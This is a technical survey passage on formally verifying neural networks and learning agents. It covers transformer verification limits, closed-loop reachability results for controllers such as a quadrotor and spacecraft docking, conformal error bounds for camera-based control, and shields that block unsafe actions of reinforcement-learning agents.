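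To close the gap, a verifier has to bound every result that the actual hardware and software could produce, and Szász and colleagues argue that this takes much more computation. They suggest using fixed-point arithmetic instead, whose rounding errors have a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent attempt to certify networks as they run on computers.

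### Transformers

Language models are *transformers*, networks in which attention layers determine how much each word influences the others. These layers are harder to bound than ReLUs because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The two vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one. The winner still left 39% of their instances unsolved, although it had solved every instance for a network almost 2,000 times as large.

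*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that, for a simplified class of transformers, deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially. It also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for more realistic transformers if their numerical precision is unlimited. A deployed transformer has fixed precision and a maximum text length, so verification is decidable in principle but may still be impractical.

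Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues let these numbers vary slightly and bounded the effects. For the first layer, their bounds are full proofs. Other researchers had described two of its attention heads as doing the same job, but when every number could change by up to 0.0005, one head kept its main target in all 60 test sentences and the other in only one.

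For several layers together, the method estimates the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor, so the results are not strict proofs. The changes are also very small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A region of this size contains no text except the original sentence.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used larger regions that include the synonyms of each word, but verified only one layer at a time. They bounded how far a layer's output can differ from the output of a simpler network that researchers use to explain it. Because current verifiers can't handle all of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff propose joining the layers by proving that everything one layer can produce lies in the region verified for the next. For this to work at one of GPT-2's middle layers,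 the verified region would have to be about five times as large.

### The distance to current language models

The open-weight language model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Faster computers and better bounds may reduce this gap, but it is less clear what properties anyone would want to prove about such a model.

Local robustness doesn't transfer well to text. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. GPT-2 therefore fails a requirement that the prediction never change, and such a requirement would be strange, since a different word can properly lead to a different continuation.

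The sentence benchmark in the competition comes closer to a useful specification. It has two small networks, one meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one that classifies medical queries. Each region is a box around a group of generated paraphrases of example sentences, which a separate language model converted to lists of 30 numbers. The network has to classify every point in the box correctly. Across both networks, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, the box may miss a paraphrase that nobody generated, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

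For a requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon", the region would have to contain every text a user might write. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. The condition would have to apply to a whole answer, which a language model produces one token at a time. It would also have to define exactly which answers count as help.

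## From 2018: neural networks steering a physical system

A network that steers a vehicle runs many times a second, and each action affects the state it must respond to next. A proof about a single pass can show that the network always brakes when an obstacle is less than 10 m away, but not that the vehicle stops in time, because that also depends on the speed, the brakes and everything the network does over the following seconds. Proving that the vehicle stops in time requires analysing the *closed loop*, which is the controller and the system it steers, acting together over time.

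The same network can meet a specification in one closed loop and violate it in another. Althoff and colleagues give an example in their 2026 report on a yearly competition for tools that analyse such loops. A network has half a second to push a tilted pendulum back to within 1 radian of upright. Three tools proved that it succeeds if it updates its action 20 times a second and holds the action constant between updates. A fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse a network that reacts continuously. Under that assumption, it found a starting state from which the pendulum takes more than half a second to get there.

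Whether a network's advice is safe can also depend on how the pilot responds. In another problem, nine small networks of the ACAS X type advise a pilot who is descending towards an aircraft about 130 feet below. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. If the descent starts at 22.5 feet per second, the advice is safe for a pilot who always responds with medium force, but not for one who always picks the permitted response that brings the aircraft closest. The advice is safe for both pilots at 19.5 feet per second and for neither at 25.5. No tool covered a pilot whose response varies from one second to the next.

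### One step around the loop

Most tools extend the set propagation that engineers already used for machines without networks. Each step of the loop has three stages:

1. Enclose all the states the machine may be in.
2. Bound the actions the network can choose in any of those states.
3. Push the states and actions through the dynamics until the network next acts. The result is the enclosure for the next step.

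Errors from one step feed into the next, so a careless analysis can go wrong quickly. Suppose a cart is at most 1 m from a marker, on either side, and the network halves the distance at every step. From position *x*, the network moves the cart by −0.5*x*, which is between −0.5 and 0.5 m. A program that adds the two intervals gets a new position between −1.5 and 1.5 m. To reach 1.5 m, a cart at 1 m would have to move away from the marker. This network never does that, but the intervals don't record how the move depends on the position. After ten steps the real cart is within a millimetre of the marker, while the computed interval extends 58 m each way.

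The remedy is to track how the action depends on the state. Suppose a verifier can show that the action is within 0.1 m of −0.5*x*. The next position is then within 0.1 m of 0.5*x*, so it lies between −0.6 and 0.6 m, and over further steps the bound shrinks toward 0.2 m. The tool CROWN-Reach does this by combining linear bounds on the network, from the α,β-CROWN team, with Taylor models of the machine.

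Analysts also split the starting set. In a smaller set, fewer of the network's units are undecided, so the bounds on its actions are tighter. Even with plain intervals, if the program divides the cart's starting range into ten pieces, the pieces together cover −0.6 to 0.6 m after one step, instead of −1.5 to 1.5 m. But each piece still grows by half at every step, so splitting only delays the problem. It also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, as it does for machines without networks.

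### A quadrotor in 1,024 pieces

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe how five tools did on 12 problems. The largest proof was about a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has 12 state variables and is controlled by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. Its initial position and velocity are uncertain by 0.4 in every direction, and it has to settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m over a horizon of 5 seconds.

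CORA proved this in about 30 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took about 3,485 seconds. JuliaReach could not prove or disprove it, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables. Covering the original set would require 10¹² pieces of that size, which would take about 300,000 years at ten seconds each.

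The organisers kept the same 12 problems in 2026, when four of the tools returned. The times changed, but the lists of proved, refuted and undecided problems were essentially the same. These are some of the 2026 results:

| Problem | State variables | Network decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
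| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach 3,466, JuliaReach undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach 135 seconds, CORA 412, JuliaReach failed |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | CORA 2.3 seconds, JuliaReach 7.6, CROWN-Reach 22, immrax 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | CORA 227 seconds, for a smaller starting set |

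Refuting a specification takes much less work than proving it, since one run that violates it is enough. Three tools each showed within seven seconds that another problem with 12 variables, a simplified aircraft, violates its specification.

### What makes a loop hard to verify

The docking problem has only four variables, yet no tool has solved it, so the number of variables is not the whole explanation. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Althoff and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of this limit, which is unlike any other specification in the competition. The starting set also leaves little room for error. At its nearest corner, 99 m from the target, the limit is 0.403 m per second and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m per second, so an over-approximation that is 2% too wide fails at once. JuliaReach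 did find a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

Errors build up over a long horizon, and the number of decisions matters as well as the number of seconds. The network that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, making ten times as many decisions as the quadrotor's network. CORA could verify the network only for a starting set 40% as wide in each variable, less than 3% of the original volume.

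Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, met the same difficulty with controllers that plan several moves ahead by gradient descent instead of using a network. They describe a cart and pole with four variables as harder to verify than a drone with six, because its dynamics are more complicated and its controller has to plan further ahead. The expression the controller uses to improve its first move has 75 terms for the drone and more than 31,000 for the cart and pole.

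How a network is trained also strongly affects how hard it is to verify. In the navigation problem, a robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal within 6 seconds. The organisers supplied two networks of the same size. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the first. For the second, the training program treated each state as a small set and adjusted the weights according to everything the network might do within that set. In 2025, CORA needed about 423 seconds and repeated splitting for the first network and 2 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. The other tools have no proof for the first network in either year. Engineers who intend to verify a controller therefore have reason to plan for verification before they train it.

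None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons, whereas the image classifier in the network competition had 138 million parameters. Loose bounds are acceptable for a classifier because the verifier uses them only once, but in a closed loop it has to reuse them at every step.

Some of the growth comes from set propagation itself. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared their grid-based method with NNV, a set-propagation tool, on a rover with three state variables. Each method computed the starting states from which the rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid-based method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV had to enclose its set in a box at every step, so the wrapping effect probably explains much of the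 difference. The grid avoids this but becomes too large beyond a few dimensions.

### Cameras and laser scanners

In most of these problems the network receives exact numbers for position and speed. A real vehicle has to estimate them from a camera or laser scanner, and no formula gives the image for each state. The image also depends on the light, the weather and everything else in view. Even a greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels has 240,000 values. Analysts therefore replace the sensor with something simpler.

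One replacement is an optics formula that traces light or laser beams through a known scene. Such formulas are manageable, but Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that these formulas miss effects such as reflected laser beams.

Another replacement is a second network trained to generate the image for a given state. A verifier can join it to the controller and analyse the two as one large network. This approach is hard to scale to a closed loop, and the proof covers only generated images. Geng and colleagues consider it an open question whether these are a valid substitute for real ones.

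The simplest option is to leave out the image and assume that the controller receives the true state plus a bounded error. Lin and colleagues did this for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m per second and has to stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a camera on the wing. The researchers measured the network's errors on flight simulator images and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. With the original controller, the aircraft stays on the runway for any errors within bounds that cover up to 99.68% of those measured.

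This is weaker than it sounds, because the percentage applies to each image separately. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, or 200 during the run. If the errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one exceeded its bound. Such an error wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer rule that out, so engineers need a bound that holds for a whole run.

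### Conformal prediction over a whole run

Conformal prediction, which some run-time monitors use to set their margins, can supply this bound. Here the score of each recorded run is its largest perception error. The score of a new run has to be *exchangeable* with the *N* recorded ones, which means that reordering the *N* + 1 scores does not change their joint probabilities. If engineers accept a failure chance of α, then

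P(new score ≤ *k*-th smallest recorded score) ≥ 1 − α, where *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 1,500 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 1,426th smallest score.

Single images aren't exchangeable, because consecutive images are alike and the errors depend on where the vehicle is. Setting a separate bound for every time step and dividing α among the steps would need at least 1,799 runs to give a finite bound for 90 steps. Scoring whole runs avoids this. Runs are exchangeable if engineers draw each starting state independently from the same distribution and leave everything else unchanged.

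Feedback makes the last condition hard to meet. A perception error changes the action, which changes where the vehicle goes and therefore what the camera captures next. The recorded errors therefore depend on the controller, so if engineers retrain it, they have to record the runs again. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, note that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate exchangeability.

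Engineers can use an error bound in an ordinary reachability analysis. The resulting sets contain the vehicle's whole path with probability at least 1 − α. Like the margins of run-time monitors, this guarantee is an average over runs, so it doesn't cover every starting state.

### Mountain Car through a blurred camera

Geng and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second network with two layers of 16 neurons controls the thrust. They blurred the images, which made the position errors much larger in some places than in others. They therefore divided the track into regions, each with its own error bound, and used a search algorithm to choose the boundaries.

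They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The target was 95%. They compared the result with an older method whose bounds vary with time instead of position:

| Method | Total width of the reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
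| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Older method, best version | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

More regions don't automatically help, because they have to share the permitted 5%. With seven equal shares, each bound is the tenth largest of 1,500 errors instead of the 75th largest. More regions can still help if errors are small in most of them. They take more computing time because a set that straddles a boundary has to continue separately on each side.

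Geng and colleagues present the blur as a test of changed conditions because the position network had trained on unblurred images, but the runs used to set the bounds were blurred too. The guarantee would not cover fog or a dirty lens unless the researchers recorded new runs.

Their second test was a model racing car, a tenth of full size, that takes a corner with a laser scanner. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the scanner's error leaves the direction in doubt, the analysis has to follow both possibilities, so the number of branches can double at each of the 50 steps. To limit this, the researchers merged similar branches:

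| Maximum number of branches | Guaranteed distance from the wall | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 500 | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

Beyond 100 branches, more computation didn't improve the safety margin, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches multiply.

### A small controller around a large planner

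Robots increasingly get their routes from networks with millions of parameters, far too many for closed-loop verification. Nath and colleagues take one fixed route from such a network and train a small network to keep the robot on it. The verifier then has to examine only the small network, the robot's dynamics and a list of waypoints.

For a drone with 12 state variables, the small network had two layers of eight neurons. The planner was a diffusion network, which generates a route by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The verifier took 2,153 seconds to prove that the drone avoids a spherical obstacle for 100 steps, or 5 seconds of flight. But when the group analysed a planner with three layers of 256 neurons directly, the computed set grew without limit, even though the actual paths stayed close together.

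The proof holds for one route, a small set of starting states, disturbances within a known bound and obstacles in known places. To keep some of the variety in the planner's routes, Nath and colleagues build a library of verified routes. At run time the planner proposes a route, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, only 8 of 50 runs were safe when the small network followed the proposed routes directly. The library contains only routes that have been verified as safe, but the robot can't take any others.

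The stored sets can also be reused when obstacles move. The robot's own motion hasn't changed, so a program only has to check which sets overlap the new obstacles. This took about an eighth of a second for a library covering a large range of starting positions. The proof holds only if the robot has the correct obstacle positions.

The group also compared their method with simulation. In a million random runs of a simpler drone, they found only seven collisions. The reachable set overlapped the obstacle immediately. Such an overlap can be a false alarm, but the seven collisions confirmed that this one was real.

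### Learning a certificate with the controller

A barrier certificate avoids the build-up of errors, because a verifier only has to check that no single step of the loop leaves the region the barrier encloses. When the barrier and the controller are both networks, a program can train them together. If no barrier fits the current controller, training can change the controller until one does.

The drawback is that the proof has to cover the whole enclosed region, rather than a thin tube around the actual paths, and this gets harder with every added variable. Camera errors are another difficulty because, as Lin and colleagues note, a barrier of one common type may not exist if the errors are too large.

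Skipping verification is risky. Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier that overrides the controller when an action looks unsafe. Training had enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states, and 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, the analysis can show what to change. Lin and colleagues' taxiing aircraft could leave the runway at an error coverage of 99.7%. Its controller has only two adjustable numbers, which set how strongly it reacts to the estimated offset and heading. Each check took at most two seconds, so the researchers could map which combinations are safe and pick a better one. The worst-case paths also showed that some controllers overcorrected when the camera misjudged the offset, and others drifted sideways while the aircraft appeared to be pointing straight ahead.

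A network has thousands of weights, too many to map every combination. Engineers can retrain it on the counterexamples, but changing one weight may alter the action in any state, so they have to repeat the whole proof. If the verifier's result is inconclusive, there may be no counterexample to train on. Training for tighter bounds, as in the navigation problem, is then more promising.

Changing the conditions in which a network works is sometimes easier than changing the network. Lin and colleagues studied a lunar rover that navigates by camera at night. Its position error grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction while its headlights are off and returns to zero when they come on, but keeping them on uses a lot of energy. They bounded the network's actions with α,β-CROWN, which took about 30 minutes, then calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state.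 The resulting rule turns the lights on just before that time runs out. Because the bounds on the network are loose, the lights come on slightly earlier than they would with the conventional controller the network imitates.

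## From 2018: shields that block unsafe actions of learning agents

Closed-loop verification must account for every action a network might choose, which has so far limited it to small networks. A *shield* blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. Engineers compute it from a model of the environment, without analysing the agent's network. As in the Simplex architecture, the guarantee holds however the network chooses its actions, so shields suit agents that are still learning.

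In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards. A programmer can attach a penalty to collisions, but the agent has to collide to learn from it, and may still choose an unsafe action after training. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced shields for hardware and other systems that respond continually to their surroundings. They expected the method to scale because even a complex system tends to have few critical properties. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018. Their shields rule out individual actions and leave the agent free to choose among the rest, rather than handing the machine over to a fallback controller.

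### Deleting the losing states

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall. Its distance *d* is a whole number from 0 to 10 and its speed *v* a whole number from 0 to 3, which makes 44 states. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, to *v′*, and then *d* falls by *v′*. It crashes if *d* would drop below 0. The shield comes from a process of deletion:

1. Delete every state in which all actions lead to a crash. These are speed 3 at distance 0 or 1, and speed 2 at distance 0.
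2. Delete every state in which each action leads to a crash or to a deleted state. At speed 3 and distance 2, braking leads to speed 2 at distance 0, which is already gone, and keeping the speed leads to a crash. This state goes too.
3. Repeat stage 2 until there is nothing left to delete. Here the next round finds nothing, and 40 states survive.

A vehicle at speed *v* that brakes as hard as it can travels (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 0 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2 before it stops. The remaining states are exactly those in which *d* is at least *v*(*v* − 1)/2.

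The shield allows an action only if it leads to a surviving state. At distance 5 and speed 3, keeping the speed would bring the vehicle to distance 2, where it would need a distance of 3 to stop, so the shield forbids it. Braking leads to speed 2 at distance 3, where the vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop, so the shield allows it. Every surviving state has at least one allowed action, because states without one were deleted.

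Usually something besides the agent, such as wind or another vehicle, also affects what happens next. The construction then treats the environment as an opponent in a *safety game*. It deletes a state if, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a crash or a deleted state. The remaining states form the *winning region*. This construction is the finite counterpart of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains that it takes time proportional to the size of the game's graph.

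Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent operates the inlet valve and must learn to save energy, although nobody knows how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 more could flow in before the valve may close again.

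Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that such a shield blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action creates a risk of violation whatever the agent does next.

The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the tank filled at 3 litres per second, this would count as a win for the shield in the game, since the shield only has to work where the model is correct. In the paper's construction, the shield then allows every action from that point on. An engineer would therefore want a run-time monitor that reports any departure from the model, and a plan for responding to it.

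### The state explosion again

With several moving obstacles, a shield may have to track a separate distance and closing speed for each one. For *k* obstacles that makes 44ᵏ states:

| Obstacles | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 3 | 85,184 |
| 5 | 165 million |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |

A shield is subject to the same state explosion as a model checker, unless its model leaves out details that don't affect safety. If all the obstacles are stationary and in the same lane, only the nearest one matters, and 44 states are enough. The model can also leave out the destination, the cargo and anything else that only affects how well the agent does its job. The shield for the water tank, for example, contains nothing about energy.

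Koenighofer and colleagues say that shields can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Tools in everyday use are more limited. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that their program Tempest still lists states one by one, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods.

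Another way to save work is to compute the shield while the agent is running. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) evaluates actions over a limited number of future steps, so the program doesn't analyse states that the agent never comes near. The engineer has to choose a long enough lookahead, and the computer has to finish the analysis before the next decision. If a vehicle at distance 5 and speed 3 keeps its speed for one more step, a crash is inevitable, but braking from then on delays the crash until the third step. A lookahead of two steps would miss the crash and allow the vehicle to keep its speed.

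A *compositional* shield splits the problem between agents. For ten vehicles following a leader in a line, a joint shield would need all ten gaps and all eleven speeds, or about 10¹⁷ states. Each follower could instead have its own shield with 176 states, based on its gap, its speed and the speed of the vehicle in front. This shield must assume that the vehicle in front never reverses or brakes harder than the model allows, which that vehicle's own shield can guarantee. The guarantees then build on one another from the leader backwards. Pranger and Könighofer point to work from 2025 that uses this kind of reasoning to make shields for several agents more scalable. This approach helps most when each agent affects only a few others. On an open warehouse floor, where any cart may meet any other, such simple assumptions are harder to find.

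### Uncertain positions and continuous motion

So far the shield has had exact information about the vehicle's state. If a sensor can only narrow the distance to 4, 5 or 6, the shield must allow only actions that are safe at all three distances. At speed 3, keeping the speed would be safe at distance 6 but not at 4 or 5, so the vehicle has to brake.

A complete shield of this kind would need an entry for every set of states the vehicle might be in, and 44 states have about 1.8 × 10¹³ subsets. Finding the best policy under partial observation is hard or even undecidable, depending on the problem. Koenighofer and colleagues note that researchers have still computed cautious shields, which allow only some of the safe actions, for non-trivial examples.

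For machines that move continuously, engineers can divide the state space into cells and allow an action only if it is safe from every point in the cell. They can also enclose the machine's possible motion in zonotopes and replace an unsafe action with a safe one, or have a theorem prover derive the conditions under which an action is safe. Engineers already used these methods for continuous machines, and the methods have the same drawbacks in shields. If an enclosure is loose, the shield blocks some safe actions.

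### Shields that accept some risk

Treating the environment as an opponent can rule out nearly every state. If the vehicle's brakes may fail at any step, an opponent could make them fail every time, so any vehicle that starts moving might hit the wall. Only the 11 states with speed 0 count as safe, and the shield never lets the vehicle start moving.

A *probabilistic shield* uses an MDP instead. For each action in each state, it uses value iteration or a similar algorithm to compute the lowest crash probability the agent can still achieve after taking that action. It blocks the action if this probability is above a chosen limit.

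If the brakes fail in one attempt out of ten, leaving the speed unchanged, the figures for speed 3 are:

| Distance | Risk if it brakes | Risk if it keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.7% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 100% |

At distance 6, the vehicle could safely do either if its brakes were reliable, but with these brakes and a 5% limit on risk, it has to brake. At distance 5, no action meets the limit, so the agent should not get there. If it does, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least risky action.

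The calculation usually covers a limited period, such as a mission or the life of a battery. Over unlimited time, even a very rare failure becomes almost certain if it can happen at every step, and the shield would again block nearly every action.

### Small risks that add up

Capping the risk of each action doesn't cap the risk of a whole run. Suppose a cart makes 20 trips, and on each one it can take a shortcut with a 4% chance of a collision or a detour with none. A shield with a limit of 5% allows the shortcut every time, because the cart could still take the detour on all its remaining trips. But a cart that takes the shortcut on all 20 trips has a 56% chance of colliding.

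The obvious remedy is to keep a record of the risk the agent has already taken. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can always keep the risk of a run below a given limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone. The reason is easy to see in a small example. A cart enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. In either one it can stop, or drive on into a certain collision, and the specification allows a 50% chance of collision overall. (This is a strange specification, but it keeps the numbers simple.)

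A policy is acceptable if the cart stops in one corridor and collides in the other, but not if it collides in both. When the cart is about to collide on the left, the shield can't determine whether the policy is acceptable, because that depends on what the cart would have done on the right. Blocking the collision may interfere with an acceptable policy, but permitting collisions in both corridors can raise the total risk to 100%.

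Heck and colleagues study several ways to deal with this. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else, so it permits both collisions and can break the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as unsafely as possible, so it blocks both. A *saturated* shield fixes its choices in advance, for instance by permitting the collision on the left and blocking the one on the right. It keeps to the limit, and permitting anything more would break it.

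Their program approaches a saturated shield by starting with one that allows only the safest actions. It checks each choice the agent made in past runs and permits it if even the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. It can also do this during operation, but only between runs, because a shield that updated mid-run could permit the collision in whichever corridor the cart entered, and the total would be 100% again.

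They tested this on small simulated tasks. The table gives the probability of reaching a forbidden state, and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed, for agents trained without regard to safety and a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Power management (797 states): risk | Actions allowed | Drone delivery (87,000 states): risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | all | 91.2% | all |
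| Safest actions only | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Limit on the risk each action adds | 47.9% | about 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Built from recorded runs | 9.7% | 90.8% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built during operation | 6.2% | 87.0% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

Limiting the risk of each action had no effect on power management. On the drone task, it gave less risk and more freedom than the shields with a guarantee, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand.

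Computing the underlying probabilities took less than a second for each model, and the shield built during operation handled about 900 decisions a second on the drone task. The computation assumes that the engineer knows every relevant probability exactly.

### Learning the model from data

Their dependence on that assumption is probably the most serious objection to shields. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield does not protect against it. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep an agent out of any state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

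When only the probabilities are unknown, engineers can estimate them from data and allow for the error. Suppose the brakes failed in 10 of 100 tests. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. A *robust* shield uses the worst value in the interval, and at 17.6% even braking from speed 3 at distance 6 carries a 10.7% risk. If the limit is 5%, the vehicle would have to slow below speed 3 before reaching distance 6. With 1,000 failures in 10,000 tests, the interval narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%. The worst-case risk of braking then falls to 4.1%, which is within the limit, so the shield can accept the state.

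Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields like this for two versions each of three simulated tasks, using up to 20,000 samples of every action in every state. The shield gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. For comparison, they built shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. With small and moderate samples, those shields often missed the required level of safety, while the robust ones met it. Agents with robust shields earned less reward when data was scarce, and in one version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were not enough to build a robust shield.

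They measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, averaged over three training runs, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof. The proof requires the engineer to know which transitions exist, or to assume a minimum probability for any that do, because no amount of data can show that an event is impossible. It also requires sampling every action in every state, which is easy in a simulator but on a real machine would mean trying the dangerous actions too.

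*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) avoids new trials by using records of an existing policy. The program must be given the unsafe states and the possible transitions, and it estimates the rest. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times on four tasks. In the largest, a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield scored better than the average run without one, for every amount of data tested. On the smaller tasks, the advantage shrank as the amount of data increased. These shields limit the risk of each action from the current state onwards but ignore risks already taken, so small risks can still add up over a run.

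Other methods need less knowledge at the start and give a weaker or more gradual guarantee. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds an approximate model while the agent trains, so early in training there may be no evidence that an action is dangerous. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a proof that contains unknown quantities and lets the shield allow more actions as measurements narrow those quantities down. For the vehicle, brake strength could be one such quantity.

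Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model altogether. They train a network to estimate the lowest future cost that the agent can still achieve after each action, where a cost might be a point for every step spent in a hazardous area. Their shield mixes the agent's choice with the apparently safest action as often as necessary to keep the expected cost within a budget. If the network's estimates are never wrong by more than Δ, the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

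2Δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which costs count for less with each step into the future. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the excess could be 20. The budget was 10 in most of their experiments, so the bound is useful only if the network is extremely accurate everywhere, and nobody verified that.

In practice the method did much better than its bound. On four of six simulated robot tasks, the cost stayed within the limit either throughout training or after a short initial phase. On the other two, where a robot must reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, the average cost stayed below or close to the limit, but some runs exceeded it. The agent also received less reward on these two tasks than agents that gave safety less weight. These results are good evidence about the six tasks, but they are not a proof of safety like the one from the 602-state game for the water tank.

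### When the safest action is to do nothing

A strict shield can push an agent towards behaviour that is safe but doesn't complete the task. Galesloot and colleagues saw such behaviour on a task called Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with holes in the ice. With little data, the shielded agents almost never fell in, but they didn't reach the other side. The agents without a shield didn't reach it either, and they also chose unsafe actions. The shield therefore didn't cause the failure, and it prevented harm until there was enough data to do better.

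A shield can be so strict that it lowers the agent's reward. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. Their shields limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. The shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly all the way round a building, which lowered its final reward. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the drone could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It learned faster and earned more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield.

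Raising the limit is therefore a reasonable answer to the freezing problem, as long as the people affected can accept the risk. Improving the model also helps, because much of the caution comes from possibilities that a more accurate model would rule out.

It is harder to make the shield enforce progress. An engineer can include a deadline in the game, such as delivering the package within 30 minutes. Without a deadline, delivery is a liveness property. A shield can still prevent the drone from draining its battery and making delivery impossible, but the package arrives only if the agent eventually tries the actions the shield still allows. If the shield has to force a delivery, there is no obvious moment to intervene, because the agent might have delivered the package on its own a little later.

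### Training with a shield

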